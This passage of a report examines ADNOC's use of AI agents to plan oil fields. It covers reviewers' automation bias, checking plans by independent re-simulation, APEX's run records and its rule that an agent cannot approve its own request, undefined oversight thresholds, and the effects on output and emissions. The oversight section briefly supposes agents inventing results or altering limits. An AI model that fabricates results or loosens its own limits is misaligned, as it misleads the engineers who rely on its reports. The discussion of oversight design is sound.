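Good records help only if people use them, and experiments in other fields suggest that people may accept an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

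Experience helped a great deal, which is encouraging for a company with thousands of engineers. But even the experts misread more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions, even though they did this task every day.

Management consultants had similar trouble in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The researchers gave them a business case in which the spreadsheet figures were misleading unless read alongside interview notes. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. A current model would probably solve that case, but people could still make the same mistake when an agent produces a convincing answer from incomplete data, such as a drilling schedule that ignores the processing plant's limits.

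These experiments had answer keys, so the researchers could count the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also uses questions with known answers, such as whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). A participant could check that answer with a simple experiment, but the reviewer of a field plan may never find out which of two plans was better.

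Reviewing plans may also become harder as the agents improve, because a person who has approved 50 good plans in a row may start to skim. ADNOC could measure this by planting errors in some plans and recording how many its reviewers found. If agents made a serious error in 5% of plans and reviewers caught 80% of them, about 1% of the approved plans would still contain one. A second reviewer would help most by working separately, without seeing the first one's verdict.

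### Traceable steps and independent simulation

Supporters of agents reasonably reply that engineers can check a plan by simulating it again, rather than having to judge it by reading it. The radiologists had no comparable way to check a suggestion. Finding a good plan may take 1,000 simulations, but checking it takes far fewer. If each simulation takes four hours, 100 computers could test one plan against 100 versions of the reservoir in four hours.

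Luo's APEX software shows how this could work. For each run it records the software version, the machine and a digital fingerprint of every input, so a reviewer can tell whether a file has changed. Luo ran the same history match on two machines and got identical results. The software also rejects any setting it does not recognise, whereas a less strict program might ignore a misspelt name and use a default. This check would not have caught the problem at SINTEF, because the default there was a valid setting.

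APEX limits what its agents can do. Before a run starts, the software calculates the largest number of simulations it could need and waits for approval if that number is above a limit, normally 20,000. An agent cannot approve its own request. Ordinary code works out the facts, decisions follow fixed rules, and any comment from a language model has to agree with the facts. Luo describes the agents as advisory and does not present them as validated scientific decision makers. ADNOC wants its agents to do more, so it cannot copy the design unchanged, but it could adopt the records and the approval step.

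A second simulation will expose invented results, altered limits and errors by a surrogate model, but not a mistake that both simulations share. If the geological model leaves out a fault, every simulator will let oil flow across the place where the fault should be, and all the runs will agree. To check the geology, ADNOC would need a new well, or a second team to interpret the original data without seeing the agent's model. Either would take weeks or months, so the company would have to decide which plans to check this way.

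Price forecasts need a separate check, because a reservoir simulation does not test them. The simplest check is to recalculate each plan's value at several oil prices and see whether a different plan has the highest value.

### What the companies have not defined

ADNOC has not announced which decisions are consequential enough to fall under the promise of expert oversight. The threshold could depend on money, safety or whether engineers can undo the decision. Money alone would be a poor guide, because closing a well for a day may cost $100,000 and do no lasting harm, whereas injecting water into the wrong layer could cost less at first and trap oil permanently. APEX's limit is easier to enforce because it is a number of simulations, which software can count exactly.

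The timing of the review matters as much as the threshold. If an agent scores 10,000 plans and presents the best three, it has made most of the decision before an engineer sees any of them. The three may be so similar that choosing among them changes little. ADNOC could require the agent to include at least one plan with a different layout, or have engineers set the criteria before the search begins.

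It is also unknown what the system does when nobody responds to a recommendation. A recommendation about tankers may expire within hours. If the system goes ahead unless someone objects, a busy night shift could approve dozens of decisions by default. If it waits for an answer, ADNOC could lose some of the speed it is paying for. Waiting seems safer for anything that affects wells or plants, and ADNOC could make exceptions for routine bookings.

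Reviewers need the authority to reject a plan as well as information about it. The companies have not announced who has that authority, whether that person reports to the manager who wants the plan approved, or how many errors would lead ADNOC to suspend an agent. ADNOC may have settled these questions internally.

### From test models to ADNOC's fields

Test results apply only in part to ADNOC, and some of the differences make the results look too favourable. PUNQ-S3 and the model in the planning test are public, and researchers have written about them for years. GPT-6 Astra may have learned something about their geology in training, which it could not have done for ADNOC's confidential data. The same applies to questions from textbooks. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) labels each of its 505 questions with the risk that models had already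 seen it.

The test models were also clean and fairly small. The largest had about 72,000 active cells, while models of giant fields can have millions. Its files came from one source and used consistent names and units. ADNOC's records come from decades of work by different teams and contractors, and matching pressure readings to wells may cause more errors than the reservoir engineering.

Differences in software may matter less. Song and colleagues used open-source simulators and ADNOC may well use commercial ones, but the file formats overlap. Luo's software, for example, can import input files for both the open-source OPM Flow and the commercial Eclipse. An agent that has learned to edit one kind of file would have less to learn to edit the other, though it would still need to be tested on each program's default settings.

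Other differences favour ADNOC. In the first three CNPC tests, GPT-6 Astra had no tools for analysing the files, and in the fourth GPT-6.1 Sol had to write its own. ADNOC can give its agents established software, years of engineers' notes and specialists who correct them. The models are also improving quickly, so a weakness measured in May may be gone by December.

On balance, the tests support using agents to set up simulations, diagnose poor history matches and suggest well positions for engineers to simulate. They provide much less support for letting agents choose a final plan or change production in response to prices, and ADNOC would have to run its own trials of those uses.

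## Estimated effects on output and emissions

If agents improve ADNOC's field plans, the company could produce oil more cheaply, recover more of it, or both. The published estimates of these effects cover the whole industry or the United States, so they are only a rough guide to the effects in Abu Dhabi.

### Cost and recovery

In 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated the savings if whole sectors adopted AI applications already in use by companies, with adoption occurring by 2035. According to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, this "Widespread Adoption Case" assumes that companies overcome many of today's barriers, such as poor access to data and a lack of skills. The agency does not treat it as a forecast.

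The IEA estimated that AI could cut the cost of finding, developing and operating a new deepwater oil field by up to 10%, or roughly $2.50 a barrel. Its example was a field with 25 million barrels that, before these savings, would cost about $10 a barrel to develop and $15 a barrel to operate. The savings would come from drilling fewer exploration wells, aiming production wells better and needing fewer workers. Older facilities may save less, because many lack the equipment that AI needs and adding it costs money. ADNOC's big fields are onshore or in shallow water, and several are more than 50 years old.

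The IEA's 2026 update, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, found that the energy industry was still adopting AI slowly and in a fragmented way, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. ADNOC has moved faster, so it may come closer to the IEA's optimistic case than most producers will.

Goldman Sachs was more optimistic about the United States, estimating that AI could cut the cost of drilling new wells by about 30% and add 8–20%, or 10 to 30 billion barrels, to recoverable reserves, according to the IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids*. Much American oil comes from shale, where wells leave most of the oil behind, so better methods could raise recovery more there than in Abu Dhabi.

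Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* reported that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated AI could give the industry access to another 470 billion barrels in existing fields worldwide. That would last almost 13 years at 100 million barrels a day. How much of it companies would produce depends on the oil price and how much they invest.

### Global emissions

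In August 2026, Will Alpine, Nathan Geldner, Holly Alpine and Maksym Chepeliev published one of the first estimates of how AI in oil and gas production affects the climate. They collected data and forecasts of how much AI helps fossil fuel and renewable energy companies, and converted these into productivity gains. A 5% gain, for example, means the same workers and equipment produce 5% more oil. They put the gains into a model of the world economy, varied the level of AI adoption from none to heavy, and adjusted the results to fit the IEA's projections for 2035.

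In the model, AI in fossil fuel production added 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.2–4.8% of energy emissions in 2024. The estimate varies about fourfold depending on the assumed gains. The "nearly 5 percent" at the top of Inside Climate News's report is the high end of this range. To cancel out the added emissions, AI would have to improve renewable energy four to five times as much as it improves oil and gas.

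*Counting own goals* (2026) calculated the emissions that would result if the industry's promises of extra oil came true. It called the result unrealistic, "or even absurd", and used it to show how large the promises were. In 2025, the Grantham Research Institute and the consulting firm Systemiq estimated how much AI could reduce emissions from food, power and transport, according to the LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*.

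| Estimate | What it covers | Change in yearly emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpine and colleagues | AI in fossil fuel production | +0.47 to +1.8 |
| *Counting own goals* | All the extra oil the industry promises | +7.8 to +16.6 |
| Grantham and Systemiq | Food, power and transport by 2035 | −3.2 to −5.4 |
| IEA | Industry, transport and buildings in 2035 | −1.4 |
| IEA | Continuous checks for methane leaks | −0.06 |

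AI could raise emissions from oil production while lowering them in transport, so these estimates do not necessarily conflict. The IEA's estimated savings exclude rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper. Sterman and Turliuk (2026) argue that without climate policies, such effects are likely to erode or reverse the savings from AI.

### ADNOC's capacity and wartime output

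ADNOC wants to be able to produce 5 million barrels a day by 2027, three years earlier than it first planned. It has long had spare capacity. According to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), agreements with other producers kept the UAE's average output just under 3 million barrels a day for about a decade.

The war first cut the UAE's output almost in half, but by June production was at a record.

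| Month in 2026 | UAE crude output (million barrels a day) | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February | 3.47 | Platts |
| March | 1.91 | Platts |
| May | 2.8 | IEA |
| June | 4.1 | IEA |
| September | 3.9 or 4.4 | OPEC's secondary sources or IEA |

The February and March figures come from S&P Global's *FACTBOX* (2026), and the June figure comes from gCaptain's *UAE's Oil Output Surged to Record High in June, IEA Says* (2026). The recovery depended more on shipping than on wells. Abu Dhabi used its own fleet and hired extra supertankers, many of which sailed with their transponders off. The recovery remained fragile, and in August ADNOC reported that attacks in the strait were significantly affecting its operations.

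It is unclear how much spare capacity ADNOC has left. The company puts its capacity at 4.85 million barrels a day. The IEA estimates nearly 4.4 million for the UAE, according to Baird Maritime's *IEA says UAE oil output to drive non-OPEC supply growth in 2027*. ADNOC's figure and OPEC's September output estimate would mean that more than 900,000 barrels a day of capacity stood idle, while the IEA's estimates of capacity and output would mean that the country was already producing all it could.

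Part of the gap may be capacity that ADNOC cannot easily use. The energy newsletter MEES (2025) reported that ADNOC had too few plants to process the gas that comes up with its oil, so it could not produce at full capacity without burning off some of the gas. An agent that finds better places for wells would not raise output until ADNOC built more plants.

### From barrels to tonnes

Raising output of 5 million barrels a day by 1% would add 50,000 barrels a day, or 18.25 million a year. Burning a barrel releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra oil would release about 7.8 million tonnes a year if none of it replaced other oil. That is about 0.02% of the world's energy emissions. A 5% rise, the most OpenAI reported for an unnamed energy producer, would release about 39 million tonnes a year.

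Some of the extra oil would replace other producers' oil, however. Extra supply lowers the price slightly, which leads consumers to use more and other producers to pump less. If a 1% fall in the price raises consumption by 0.2% and cuts other producers' output by 0.3%, two of every five extra barrels add to consumption and the other three replace oil from elsewhere. Emissions from burning oil then rise by 3.1 million tonnes instead of 7.8 million. If consumption rises by only 0.1%, emissions rise by 2 million tonnes.

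These responses are assumptions, and the war makes them harder to estimate. In September, according to MarineLink, every Gulf country that still had an OPEC+ quota except Oman pumped less than its quota. These countries were probably exporting as much as they could, so they would have had little reason to cut output in response to ADNOC's oil. Two months later, according to Waters in *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*, the IEA reported that supply had exceeded demand for the first time since the war began. In that market, some of the extra oil might refill depleted stockpiles and cause no emissions until someone burned it.

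Quotas could reduce the effect to almost nothing. Before the UAE left OPEC, its quota was 3.411 million barrels a day, far below its capacity. Under such a limit, a better field plan saves money but does not let the company sell more oil. The UAE has no quota now, but it could agree to one again, or the remaining members could cut their own output to support the price.

Pipeline capacity also limits exports when the Strait of Hormuz is closed. The pipeline from Habshan to Fujairah, a port outside the strait, carries 1.5 million barrels a day. ADNOC has to refine or store most of the rest of its oil, or leave it in the ground. A second pipeline should double Fujairah's export capacity in 2027. It was about half finished in June, according to Reuters reporter Ghaddar. For the next year or so, that pipeline will probably affect how much oil ADNOC sells far more than any AI agent will.

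### The dispute over AI contracts

Critics of technology companies' work for oil producers argue that better extraction raises total emissions, even if each barrel becomes cleaner. Will and Holly Alpine, who used to work at Microsoft, founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign to make this case. Clara Vondrich of the consumer group Public Citizen called the technology industry "a lead accomplice" of fossil fuel companies and objected in particular to contracts for tools designed to speed up oil production. Johanna Fornberg of Greenpeace USA accused technology companies of presenting AI as a climate solution while hiding their support for oil and gas. Vondrich and Fornberg were responding to the Alpines' August study, published nearly three months before ADNOC signed with OpenAI. However, a system that plans oil fields is the kind of tool these critics mean.

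ADNOC emphasises emissions per barrel. It wrote in a report on AI and energy that AI helps it find methane leaks, use less energy and monitor stored carbon dioxide. It expected tools from AIQ and Microsoft to cut energy use by 5–10% at pilot sites. ADNOC executive Musabbeh Al Kaabi said leaving OPEC let the UAE meet growing demand with its "lowest carbon-intensity barrels", according to Middle East Online's *ADNOC set to push shale-style oil, gas projects after OPEC exit*. Al Jaber told ADIPEC in 2025 that the world would still use more than 100 million barrels a day beyond 2040. These remarks imply that customers will buy the oil from somebody, so it is better that they buy it from a low-emission producer.

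Al Jaber made a different argument on the day of the signing, calling for investment in AI and resilient supply chains while shipping costs were surging and fuel reserves were running down (Gnana, 2026, *Dr Sultan Al Jaber urges energy security overhaul*). A country short of fuel may accept higher emissions in return for a steadier supply, a trade-off that the critics' totals do not include.

Microsoft, which also builds agents for ADNOC, takes a position close to ADNOC's. A spokesperson told Inside Climate News that technology was critical to cutting emissions across industries, and that this work had to be balanced with current energy needs.

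ADNOC's case on emissions depends on how much other oil its extra barrels replace. Suppose producing a barrel emits 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide at ADNOC and 40 kilograms at the companies whose oil it replaces. If three of every five extra barrels replace other oil, the cleaner production reduces the net increase only from 3.1 to 2.9 million tonnes a year, because burning a barrel emits far more than producing it. About 94 of every 100 extra barrels would have to replace other oil to keep total emissions from rising, which is unlikely while lower prices lead people to use more fuel. The IEA estimated that a $10 fall in the price of crude could add emissions equal to those of 20 million cars.

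If energy savings from AI cut production emissions by 10% at all of ADNOC's sites, emissions would fall by about 1.8 million tonnes a year at an output of 5 million barrels a day. On the same assumptions, this would outweigh the added emissions from a 0.5% rise in output but not from a 1% rise. ADNOC has reported that its AI tools saved up to 1 million tonnes in total over 2022 and 2023, or up to about half a million a year.

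The critics' case is weakest in its evidence that AI raises output. *Counting own goals* discusses two American companies, XTO and Valero, but acknowledges that these examples do not establish a general causal link. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which draws on interviews, reports that AI picked three drilling sites for India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation and that all three wells produced. Nobody can tell how much the AI helped without knowing how often the company's other wells succeed. Analysts quoted by Common Dreams pointed to the savings that Equinor and ADNOC report. Critics who rely on such figures will overestimate the harm if oil companies exaggerate what AI does for them.

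### Data that could decide between them

ADNOC could provide the most useful evidence by publishing production, energy use and methane leaks for each field before and after it deployed agents, and the same figures for fields without them. The data would need to include total emissions, since emissions per barrel can fall while the total rises. It would also need to show when export problems or a shortage of gas plants had held back output.

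ADNOC's investment papers could show whether AI led it to approve projects it would otherwise have rejected. If a field needed an oil price of $45 to make money under the engineers' plan and $40 under the agents' plan, ADNOC would probably have developed it under either plan at an expected price of $70. At an expected price of $42, it would have developed the field only under the agents' plan.

Determining whether a plan increases a field's total output or only produces the same oil sooner would require records covering the field's whole life. For example, if a field would otherwise produce 500 million barrels, a plan that produces them five years sooner raises emissions now and lowers them later, while a plan that recovers 550 million adds 50 million barrels to the total. ADNOC could publish its forecasts of production timing and total recovery when it approves a plan, and outside engineers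 could compare them with actual production every few years.

ADNOC's records cannot show how much other producers would cut back if ADNOC pumped more. Economists could estimate this from earlier changes in supply, preferably in peacetime, when producers can choose how much to pump. The estimate would matter most to the argument that someone else would supply the oil if ADNOC did not.
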